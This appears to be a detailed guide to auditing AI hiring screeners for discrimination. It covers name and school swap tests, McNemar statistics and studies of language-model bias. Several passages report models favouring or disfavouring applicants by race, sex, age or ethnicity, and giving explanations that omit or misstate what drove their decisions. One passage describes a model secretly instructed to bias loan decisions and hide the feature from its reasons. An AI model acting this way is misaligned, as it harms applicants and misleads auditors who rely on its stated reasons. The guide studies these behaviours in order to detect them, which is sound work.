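Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to positions with adverse impact against them. If the screener had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications and 30.7% is the share of applicants.

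Testing race and sex separately would also have missed much of the adverse impact. Only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole, but 8.5% showed it on Black women, and those positions received 43.8% of all Black women's applications. Part of the difference arises because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest pass rate, with which every other group is compared. Even so, an audit that compared only men and women would have understated the adverse impact on Black women.

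The study is limited as evidence about American hiring because only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they couldn't tell how much of any gap reflected ability.

### Missing group data

In the pymetrics data, 59.8% of applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so many of these applicants may never have been asked. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected applicants whose race they didn't know or test positions where fewer than 30 people had given their race. For Black applicants, this excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions. These gaps are good reason to think the count of people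 affected is too low, but they don't establish that 10.6% is too low as a share of positions, since the untested positions might be better or worse than the rest.

Missing answers weaken the z-test even if they are random. If 60% of the invented pool didn't report their group, 240 applicants would remain in group A and 160 in group B. The selection rates would still be about 32% and 24%, but z would fall from 2.7 to 1.7, and the auditor would no longer find adverse impact. If some kinds of applicant are less willing to answer, the rates could also be wrong. An auditor can partly check for this by comparing the overall selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't.

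Auditors can also estimate race from names and addresses. Bommasani and colleagues didn't have names and used only what applicants reported. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from census figures on the racial makeup of people with each surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 1,000 members of group A and 2 in every 1,000 of group B. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are then 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 1, which is a probability of about 57%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

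Random errors in such estimates make a gap look smaller. If the method misclassified a random 20% of each group in the invented pool, the apparent selection rates would be 30.9% and 26.2%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.85 and z would fall to 1.6, so a screener with real adverse impact would pass both tests.

Errors related to address can do the opposite. Suppose group B's 40 private-school applicants live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group A, so the method assigns all 40 to group A. Only state-school applicants are left in group B, so its apparent selection rate drops to 20%, while group A's rises to 33.8%. The ratio is now 0.59, although only 4% of applicants are in the wrong group. This matters particularly in a proxy audit, because where people live is related to their schooling as well as their race. An estimated gap is a good reason to start collecting self-reported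 data, but weak evidence on its own. Names and addresses are also little help with disability, so an auditor has to ask applicants about it.

### One model at many employers

If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, it matters a great deal whether they reject the same 40%, and an auditor can't tell from one employer's records alone.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. Someone who applies to two employers with the same model gets the same score twice. Few applicants did this, but different pymetrics models also tended to give the same result. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four.

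For comparison, they looked at a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what you would expect if each company had decided independently. The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers contacted applicants, so the screening vendor isn't the only difference.

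Language models could spread the same pattern further, because many employers can build screeners on a few popular models. *Monocultural Biases*, the September 2026 comparison of models before and after post-training, had ten models repeatedly choose between two applicants for the same job, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date. It counts an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. By this measure, 5.6% of applicants were shut out before post-training and 17.3% after it, compared with about 1% if each model's preference were an independent coin toss.

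Most of that increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. How well an applicant's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Race, sex and age together explained about 1.5% before and 1.6% after. But the share of applicants shut out differed between groups, mainly by age. After post-training, the models shut out 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. These percentages don't apply to real hiring, because one of the two applicants had to lose each time. But they give vendors and regulators, who can see decisions across many employers, a reason to check whether older applicants are being rejected by every employer.

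### Comparing outcomes with name swaps

Real applicants differ in many ways besides their group. A name-swap audit removes those differences by changing only the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) audited fourteen models this way, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs. The researchers made four pairs of profiles for each advertisement, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models judged each profile separately.

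Only pairs in which one candidate passes and the other fails provide evidence about a racial gap. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which checks whether the White-named candidate passes in significantly more or fewer of those pairs than the Black-named one. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Release | Callback rate | Pairs where only the White name passed | Pairs where only the Black name passed | Gap |
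|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.6 points in favour of Black names |

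GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no significant gap. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that models of that period generally favoured White names. It also doesn't show that the whole field has since become neutral. The gaps for OpenAI's models moved towards zero, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, still favoured Black names.

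All the racial gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. Even Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.0 points gives an impact ratio of about 0.93 for White names. The only result near the threshold is the sex gap for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, which passed women 5.8 points more often than men. With an average callback rate of 25%, that gives an impact ratio of about 0.79 for men.

A model's decisions can depend on names even when the racial gap is near zero. In 2,803 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, GPT-oss-120b passed one and rejected the other, favoring White and Black names almost equally often. It passed so few candidates overall that these pairs accounted for about 45% of its approvals. An applicant could reasonably object to these split decisions even though neither racial group lost out overall.

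The larger limitation of a name swap is that it holds school and work history fixed. Both candidates in a pair went to the same school, so any bonus the screener gives for private school goes to both. In the invented pool, where the screener rewards private schools and ignores names, a name swap would find no gap, even though the two groups' selection rates are 32% and 24%.

Outcome data shows that gap but not its cause, because the rates would look the same whether the screener was reacting to schools, names or real differences in grades. Outcome data can also miss a bias that a name swap would detect, such as an advantage for group B's names that cancels out a preference for private schools.

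An employer whose screener has passed a name-swap audit should still count how many real applicants from each group pass. If one group passes less often and the names don't explain the difference, the auditor has to examine the other features that differ between the groups, which may be qualifications, proxies or both.

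## Choosing which features to test

An application can hold hundreds of details, from the applicant's postcode to the verbs in a job description, and an auditor can't run a swap test on all of them. The formula for the group gap implies that a feature is worth testing only if it could be more common in one group than another and could change the pass rate.

A promise to take evening courses creates no gap if it is equally common in both groups, no matter how much the screener rewards it. Playing netball also creates no gap if the screener ignores it, even if many more women than men list it.

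An auditor with self-reported group data can start by counting how often each group's applications contain a feature, which takes less computation than running the screener thousands of times. But this works only for features the auditor has already thought of. Recoverability tests can help find others by identifying details that reveal an applicant's group, and automated searches can help by identifying details that change decisions.

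### Finding what reveals the group

To measure recoverability, an auditor takes applications from people whose group is known, removes names and other explicit markers, and has a model guess each applicant's group. Repeating this with different parts of the application removed helps the auditor find which parts reveal the group.

Researchers often report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. If a model labels 100 résumés as Malay and is right about 90 of them, its precision is 0.90. If there were 120 Malay résumés in total, its recall is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. With several groups, researchers average the groups' F1 scores to get a macro-F1. A model that gave every applicant the same label would get a macro-F1 of 0.10 with four equally large groups, and 0.33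 with two.

*Small Changes, Big Impact*, the Singapore study from March 2026, applied this method to 100 job descriptions in 20 occupations, none of which asked for a particular language or ethnicity. A model wrote one résumé for each job, with small weaknesses so that its score could rise or fall. The researchers then wrote 40 versions of an added section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, five for each combination of sex and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). With the original, that made 41 versions per job and 4,100 résumés in all. One of the sections for Malay men lists English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control during Friday prayers at a mosque, gym workouts and following mixed martial arts.

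None of the résumés included a name, but models identified ethnicity with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and sex with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. The researchers then tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, removing the four lists from the résumés one at a time.

| Lists left in the résumé | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Sex (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
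| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Hobbies, volunteering and activities each helped the model identify sex, so an auditor who tested only hobbies could underestimate how much the whole section reveals.

For ethnicity, removing languages had almost all of the effect, but the other lists may also carry clues. The researchers always removed languages last, so no résumé kept its mosque volunteering while losing its languages. The results show that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity in this setting, but not that removing them alone would hide it.

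*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models can infer ethnic background from a résumé's free text when the languages field is held constant. The study used 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all with the language line "English (Professional proficiency)". Only the text about community involvement, activities and interests varied, to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. On average, the models recovered the suggested background 75.7% of the time. The rate was 100% with explicit cues, but ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest cues, depending on the model. An auditor who has dealt with the languages field therefore still has to examine the free text, and should test faint cues as well as obvious ones, because obvious cues don't reveal differences between models.

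Some clues are too subtle for anyone to think of testing. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymised job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier trained on the remaining words could still tell male from female names with 82.5% accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. Gemini used *Profi* more for men. The same method hardly distinguished German from Turkish names, with accuracies of 50.0% and 52.1%.

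The profiles were identical, so in this case the language model introduced the clue. Something similar could happen when applicants give a chatbot their name and ask it to write their CV, although Leininger and colleagues didn't test applications that people had written or edited themselves.

A classifier trained on applications from people whose group is known gives an auditor a list of the words that best separate the groups. The auditor should compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the largest group. If 70% of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is already 70% accurate. The auditor should also check the list against the screener's decisions, because a classifier can find a pattern that the screener never uses.

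High recoverability is most informative about group inference, where the screener guesses the applicant's group and reacts to it, but it can be misleading about feature reward. In the invented pool of 2,000 applicants, the best possible guess of an applicant's group from school type alone is right only 60% of the time, yet rewarding private schools produced an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor who kept only features with high recoverability would drop school type and miss this disparity. It is better to keep any feature whose frequency differs substantially between groups, even if it predicts individual applicants' groups poorly.

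### Do the same clues change decisions?

*Small Changes, Big Impact* also measured outcomes, using 18 models and two formats. In one format, the model compared each résumé with the original for that job, which had no additional section, and picked one or declared a tie. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. In the other format, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job.

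Chinese men's résumés ranked highest in both formats, with an average rank of 1.32 out of eight in the comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Chinese and Caucasian résumés generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. Indian résumés did worst in the comparisons, and those of Malay women did worst in the scoring. The gap between a model's best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the format and on whether the prompt asked for reasons.

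Some of that gap is inevitable, because chance alone will put one of the eight groups first and another last. But chance wouldn't put them in a similar order in model after model. Agreement between models on the order was between 0.42 and 0.73, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

The most useful part of the study for choosing which detail to test is a smaller experiment, because a ranking of groups doesn't identify one. Four models saw résumés with only a languages line added, and the version with Chinese-associated languages won most often in all four. Its lead over the lowest-placed version was 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini but only 0.8 points in Mistral Small 3.2. Language therefore meets both conditions in this setting, at least for some models. The preference may still be justified, since Mandarin could be useful in a Singapore job that doesn't ask for it.

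The same experiment shows why the choice of comparison matters. With GPT-5-mini, the Chinese version had an 89% win rate against an original with no languages line, but even the lowest-placed version had a win rate of about 76%. Most of the advantage came from having a languages line at all. An auditor who compared only one group's version with the original could easily mistake this advantage for a preference for that group. Comparing the groups' versions with each other avoids the problem.

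Chen and Xiao found a more serious version of this problem when they didn't allow ties. Models then mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they preferred résumés with a group-neutral additional section to those with ethnic cues. This produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo résumés, which would be alarming in a real audit. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. The Singapore study allowed ties and reversed the order, so its results are safer on both counts, but its original résumé had no additional section.

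The study's other limits make its results harder to apply to real hiring. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, and people recognised them easily. When 32 working professionals in Singapore saw all four lists, they identified ethnicity with an F1 score of 1.00 and sex with a score of 0.96. Real applicants' hobbies are less obvious signals of either. The résumés were also synthetic, and the "Indian" versions used Tamil and mainly Tamil-Hindu associations, which represent only part of Singapore's Indian population. The gaps of 6 or 7 points therefore measure how models respond to strong cues, and an employer can't use them to estimate how many real applicants lose out.

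A clue can also be obvious to a model yet barely affect its output. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score each résumé against a job description, any common difference between minority and Anglo résumés was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Their test may have understated the effect, because every candidate met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone. An auditor would learn more from applicants near the cutoff. *PopResume* (2026), by contrast, classes 49 of 80 test cases as direct discrimination through characteristics the model inferred. If a model can infer a characteristic from a detail, an auditor has reason to run a swap test to find out whether that detail affects the result.

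### Searching for features that change decisions

An auditor can also start with the screener's decisions and look for whatever changes them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this in a search published in February 2026. Their aim was to find features that influence a model's decisions but are missing from the reasons it gives. The search works as follows:

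1. It sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar ones and gives three from each cluster to a language model, which proposes features that might sway a biased reader. This model sees the applications but not the screener's decisions.
2. For each feature, a model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. Another model checks a sample of these pairs for unrelated changes. The search drops the feature if fewer than 75% of the pairs are clean enough.
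3. The screener decides on a sample of the original applications and explains its reasoning. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of these answers, the search drops that feature.
4. The screener decides on both versions of about 200 applications, then on more in each later round. McNemar's test then checks whether, in the pairs where only one version passes, the feature helps significantly more often than it hurts, or the reverse.
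5. In each round, the search also reads the screener's reasons in those split pairs. If they cite the feature more than 30% of the time, the search drops it.

Because the search tests many features, the fourth step uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features. With 50 features, a result counts only if chance alone would produce one that strong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. This is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg method that Bommasani and colleagues used.

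Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on three tasks: hiring, with 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions; loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications; and university admissions, with 1,500 synthetic applications. They tested seven models, all from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

The search reported 52 effects, which changed the acceptance rate by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Leaving out Grok, 22 of them concerned sex and all favoured women, while 21 concerned race, ethnicity or religion and all favoured minorities. Grok's three effects went in the same direction. These 46 effects are not independent findings, because the search often tested the same preference in several ways, such as changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. The hiring résumés also came from Karvonen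 and Marks, who had already found effects in the same direction, and the only job tested was in software engineering. The sizes are less certain than the directions, because 17 of the 52 confidence intervals include zero.

Nearly all of these effects came from explicit or near-explicit signals of group membership, such as names and pronouns. The other six are more relevant to a proxy audit. QwQ-32B's pass rate was 4.0 points higher for applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In loan approval, three models favoured fluent English and two favoured a formal tone.

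Arcuschin and colleagues followed up the Spanish result by testing other languages on four models, with 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French changed them by −0.5 to +2.0 and German by −2.5 to +1.0. If the effect came only from knowing a second language, French and German should have helped about as much. The difference suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity. This evidence is weak because none of these results held up in the full search, and Spanish may be more useful to an American employer.

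The researchers tested the search on biases they had planted themselves. They gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to approve or reject loan applications according to a feature and to keep that feature out of its reasons. The search found 34 of 40 such biases (85%) and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because it wrongly marked the feature as cited by the model. When the instructions told the model to mention the feature, the search dropped that feature in all 40 cases, as intended.

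The 85% figure probably overstates how well the search would do in a real audit. The planted instructions were to "always" approve or reject, a much stronger preference than 3 or 4 points. The researchers also chose the planted features from those the search had already proposed, so the check couldn't measure how often the search fails to propose a feature at all.

### What the search misses

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for hidden influences, so it made sense for them to drop features that the model openly cited. An auditor looking for proxy discrimination needs to test both hidden and cited features. If a screener writes "attended a leading independent school" whenever it passes a candidate from one of those schools, the search will drop school type, even if the preference excludes a protected group. In hiring, some of the dropped features had much larger effects than any the search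 reported.

| Feature strengthened in the application | Change in pass rate | What the search did |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency in English | +21.5 points | Dropped it, since the model cited it in 79% of answers |
| Address in the job's city, not a distant country | +20.0 points | Dropped it, since the model always cited it |
| Willingness to learn | +18.0 points | Dropped it, since the model always cited it |
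| International experience | +11.5 points | Dropped it, since the model always cited it |
| Fluency in Spanish | +4.0 points | Reported it |
| Prestige of school or college | Not tested | Dropped it, since the degree changed too |

The large figures are rougher than the Spanish one because the search usually drops openly cited features after the first round. But English proficiency and address are obvious candidates for a proxy audit, whether or not an employer can justify rewarding them, because both are associated with national origin.

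The search often dropped features because the model cited them. For GPT-4.1 in hiring, it started with 90 features, dropped 59 for this reason, and reported six. An auditor can use the same method without the two filters on stated reasons, and record how often the screener cites each feature next to the size of its effect.

The filters also make it hard to compare models. Grok's answers often included guesses about applicants' backgrounds. In university admissions, 67.5% of its answers to the original applications cited the feature labelled "perceived minority", compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. In one case it inferred from the first name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to a minority, which "adds diversity value". The search dropped 69 of 79 features for Grok at this early stage and ended up reporting none. Grok's final count was zero mainly because it mentioned such features more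 than the other models did, so the count doesn't show that it was the least biased model in admissions.

The search also doesn't count citing a proxy as naming the group. Suppose an auditor changes a name from one associated with white applicants to one associated with Black applicants, and the screener explains its different decision by citing the applicant's fraternity. The search would record race as an unstated influence. That is reasonable, but the result would leave out the fraternity, which the auditor needs to examine next. For a proxy audit, it helps to keep the full text of the reasons in split pairs and look for features that tend to appear when the group changes.

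The search never tested school prestige, so the study provides no evidence that models ignore where applicants studied. It replaced applicants' institutions with Ivy League universities in one version and community colleges in the other, which often changed the degree as well, for example from a bachelor's degree at Harvard to a two-year associate degree. Only 55% of the pairs passed the quality check, which was too few to include the feature. Age failed for a similar reason. To make applicants seem older, the search added early jobs, which also gave them more experience, and none of the sampled pairs passed. To test either feature, someone would have to design the swaps by hand.

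The search can also miss features that it could test in principle. With 1,600 pairs and a typical corrected threshold, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 points, so it will miss many smaller preferences. Results also vary between runs. In five runs on loan approval with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a preference for women every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice. A model that reads 30 applications is also unlikely to propose a feature like the choice between *Fachkraft* and *Profi*. Running a word classifier alongside the search would find some of the features it misses, and people who know the job and the local schools can add others that neither method would find.

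### What written reasons can tell an auditor

Many screeners can explain their decisions, but these explanations can be wrong, so asking a screener what it relied on doesn't replace the search for features to test. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't.

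A model's explanation of its decision can be incomplete. In the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two versions of an application from a janitor with an annual income of $156,564. It rejected the version that described a Caucasian applicant, citing possible fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". It approved the version that described an African American applicant, citing a "strong income level". Both explanations were about income and each sounds plausible on its own, so only the comparison shows that something else affected the decision.

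Auditors learn more by comparing the explanations from both versions in a swap test and checking whether the same fact has changed from a strength to a weakness. In a test of school type, for instance, a gap in employment might be "a concern" for the state-school applicant and "a well-earned break" for the private-school one. An auditor who reads explanations one at a time would probably miss this change, however carefully they read.

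Models' written explanations are a good source of candidates for swap tests. In the loan task, 99 features significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, and the model cited 96 of them often enough for the search to drop them. A related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did so for 104 of 107. But the features these two models left out were sex, ethnicity and a formal tone, so these omissions matter more than their number suggests. The threshold is also generous, since a feature counts as cited even if up to 70% of the relevant answers leave it out.

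QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same underlying model, but only QwQ-32B has extra training to reason at length before it answers. Their rates were 97.0% and 97.2%, so the extra training doesn't seem to have made the reasons more complete. The evidence is limited to one pair of models and one task, but it gives an auditor no reason to trust a screener's longer explanations more.

An auditor has to test a feature even if the screener cites it. A screener might mention a private school in half of its favourable decisions but still pass the same people when the school's name changes. The citation would then misstate the reason for those decisions, and removing the preference from the prompt would achieve nothing. A screener could also favour some schools without ever mentioning them.

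*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested whether asking for reasons makes decisions fairer by running each format with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the answer. With the request, the average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. But in the comparisons the gap shrank in nine models and grew in nine, and in the scoring it shrank in eight and grew in ten. Neither split is statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that explanations make disparities worse, but it does show that an employer can't count on them to help.

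In Karvonen and Marks's Meta tests, by contrast, asking for a brief explanation removed the racial gap until the prompt became more selective, so the effect evidently depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. An auditor should therefore ask the screener for reasons only if the employer does so with real applicants, and should use the same request.

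## Testing the effect of school and university

The automated search never tested school prestige, because its swaps often changed the applicant's degree as well. An auditor can avoid that problem by writing the swaps by hand. For each application in a sample, the auditor makes two versions that differ only in whether they list a private or a state school, then counts how often the screener's decision differs between them.

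### Choosing the schools

Private and state schools usually differ in more than their fees. Suppose an auditor replaces a mixed state school in Leeds with a famous Catholic boys' boarding school in the south of England, and the boarding-school version of the application passes more often. The difference could be due to the school's fame, religion or region, or to the applicant being male. Carefully matching the schools on these traits removes most of this ambiguity.

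| What may change with the school | How to deal with it |
|---|---|
| Prestige | Pair schools with similar exam results and similar fame. In a separate test, swap a famous private school for an obscure one. |
| Region | Use two schools in the same town. |
| Religion | Pair schools of the same faith, or two with none. American public schools have no religious affiliation, so pair them with nonsectarian private schools. |
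| Sex | Pair two mixed schools, or two girls' schools. |
| Family wealth | In a separate test, add a full bursary to the private-school version. |

The last row needs the most care because private schools charge fees by definition, so an auditor can't hold fees constant. If the private-school advantage disappears when the applicant had a full bursary, the screener was probably responding to family wealth. If the advantage persists, the result is harder to interpret, because a bursary also looks like an achievement.

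An auditor can name real schools or use the labels "independent school" and "state school". Labels separate the effect of school type from any one school's reputation, but real applicants give names, so both tests are worth running. The label "public school" is risky in a British audit because it traditionally means a kind of private school in Britain, and a model could easily take it in the American sense of a state-funded school.

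The test also needs many schools. If 1,000 applications all use the same two, the result reflects those two schools much more than private education in general. *Before a Human Reads the Name* dealt with the same problem for names by using between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of race and sex, with no name on more than 12 résumés. Nobody will find that many well-matched pairs of schools, but a few dozen pairs would be much better than one.

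Two control swaps make the result easier to interpret. The first replaces one ordinary state school with another to measure how much any change of name affects the screener, because even edits unrelated to identity can alter a model's answers. The second replaces a relevant qualification with a weaker one to check that the test can detect a difference the screener should notice. For *Can AI Judge You?*, fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the résumé pairs to confirm which version was better qualified.

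### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs. Both versions get the same result in 890 of them. Only the private-school version passes in 70, and only the state-school version passes in 40. Listing a private school instead of a state school therefore raises the pass rate by (70 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

If the school made no difference, each of the 110 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

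(70 − 40)² ÷ (70 + 40) = 900 ÷ 110 ≈ 8.2

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a value of 8.2 or more about once in 240 tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and would give 7.6 here. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the preference exists but not how large it is.

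School type changes an application's chance of passing by 3 points, but the resulting gap between groups is much smaller. In the invented pool, where the groups' private-school shares differ by 20 points, the gap formula gives 0.20 × 3, or 0.6 points. If the screener passes 30% of state-school applicants and 33% of private-school ones, the two groups' selection rates are 30.9% and 30.3%, and the impact ratio is 0.98. A school preference can therefore be statistically significant and still have little effect on any protected group. But at a cutoff that passes 3% of state-school applicants and 6% of private-school ones, the same 3-point difference lowers the ratio to 0.85. This is another reason to test at the cutoff the employer uses.

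McNemar's test treats the 1,000 pairs of applications as independent, which they may not be. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs for each job advertisement, so it also calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole advertisements, each with all four of its pairs. This changed none of its main conclusions. In a school audit, the auditor should likewise sample whole pairs of schools, each with all the applications that use it. If the 1,000 pairs of applications use only five pairs of schools and one famous name accounts for all 30 of the extra passes, McNemar's test will still give a significant result, though the screener may have no general preference for private schools.

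### Repeating the prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same request. If two runs of the screener on the same application disagree 8% of the time, then even if the school has no effect, only one version will pass in about 80 of 1,000 pairs, split about 40 in each direction. In the example above, that would account for all 40 pairs in which only the state-school version passed, so they would not be evidence that the model sometimes prefers state schools.

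Randomness also makes a real effect harder to detect. If the split had been 400 to 370, the effect would still be 3 points, but McNemar's statistic would be 900 ÷ 770, or 1.2, which is far from significant. Running each version several times and comparing the shares that pass reduces this noise. The technology consultancy re-cinq does this in its résumé audit, which changes one signal at a time, such as the school, and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. The audit also replaces names, schools, employers, places and dates with neutral placeholders to test whether hiding them reduces the bias.

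A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* set it to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. That makes an experiment cleaner, but an auditor should use the employer's setting, because real applicants can lose interviews to that randomness.

### Scores, decisions and forced choices

One of the two trainee analysts scored 84 and the other 79. The cutoff was 80, so the five-point difference decided who got an interview. An applicant who scored 95 with one school and 90 with the other would get an interview either way. A test needs to record scores to detect the preference in both cases, because decisions show it only in the first.

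*Can AI Judge You?* compared scores with pass-or-fail decisions on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using four models. Scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker qualifications better. They are likely to be better at detecting the effect of a school too, so an auditor with few applications will learn more from them. But the auditor can't tell from a difference in scores how many people lose an interview. If the employer's screener produces a score, it is best to record it for both versions of an application and then apply the cutoff. Asking for scores from a screener that answers only yes or no would test a different system.

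Forced choices are the hardest to interpret. When a model has to pick one of two applicants who differ only in school type, a very slight preference for private schools could decide every comparison. A model that picks the private-school applicant 90% of the time might still give the two applicants nearly equal scores, so an auditor who saw only the win rate might overestimate the gap between groups. The win rate can't replace the difference in pass rates in the gap formula.

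### High schools in American college admissions

Practitioners swap schools in hiring audits, as in re-cinq's design, but no academic study of hiring seems to compare private with state secondary schools. The nearest evidence is a September 2025 study of college admissions by Nghiem and colleagues.

The researchers generated 30,000 synthetic applicants using statistics from the Common App, a platform for applying to many American colleges. They first drew a household income for each applicant, then made the other details depend on it. Richer applicants tended to have higher test scores, slightly better grades and more extracurricular activities, and were more likely to attend a private high school. Each profile also gave the applicant's ZIP code, whether they qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they were the first generation of their family to go to college. It gave no name,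 sex or race. It described the high school only as public or private, so no particular school's reputation could affect the result.

Four small open models (Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 and Llama 3.1, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) then acted as admissions officers for 60 colleges. Twenty of the colleges accepted fewer than 15% of applicants, twenty accepted 15–30%, and twenty accepted 30–50%. Each model judged 10,000 applicants per college twice, once with the college's broad selectivity band in the prompt and once with the exact acceptance rate, and replied only "admit" or "reject". This produced 4.8 million decisions. In about 240,000 further decisions, the models also had to explain each decision in up to five sentences.

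This isn't a swap test, because private-school and public-school applicants differed in many other ways. Nghiem and colleagues separated the influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

log-odds of admission = neighbourhood income + fee waiver + first generation + school type + academic record + selectivity band + college + prompt wording + order of details

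The regression estimates a separate weight for each item from the decisions. Neighbourhood income and academic record are grouped into fifths, from lowest to highest. The last three items are random effects, which allow for some colleges, wordings and orderings producing more admissions than others.

The table gives the results as odds ratios for attending a public rather than a private high school. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an applicant with a 30% chance of admission has odds of 0.43. An odds ratio of 0.82 for public schools multiplies those odds by 0.82, which lowers the applicant's chance from 30% to 26%.

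| Model | Decision only, selectivity band given | Decision only, exact acceptance rate given | With an explanation, selectivity band given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 | Rejected nearly everyone | Rejected nearly everyone | 1.12 |

Most of these preferences for private schools are slight. An odds ratio of 0.97 lowers a 30% chance to 29.4%, a difference that is statistically significant only because each model made 600,000 decisions per setting. Gemma's preference was larger, and asking for an explanation increased it to the point where a public-school applicant would have a 24% chance if a private-school applicant had a 30% chance. Llama favoured public schools once it was asked for an explanation.

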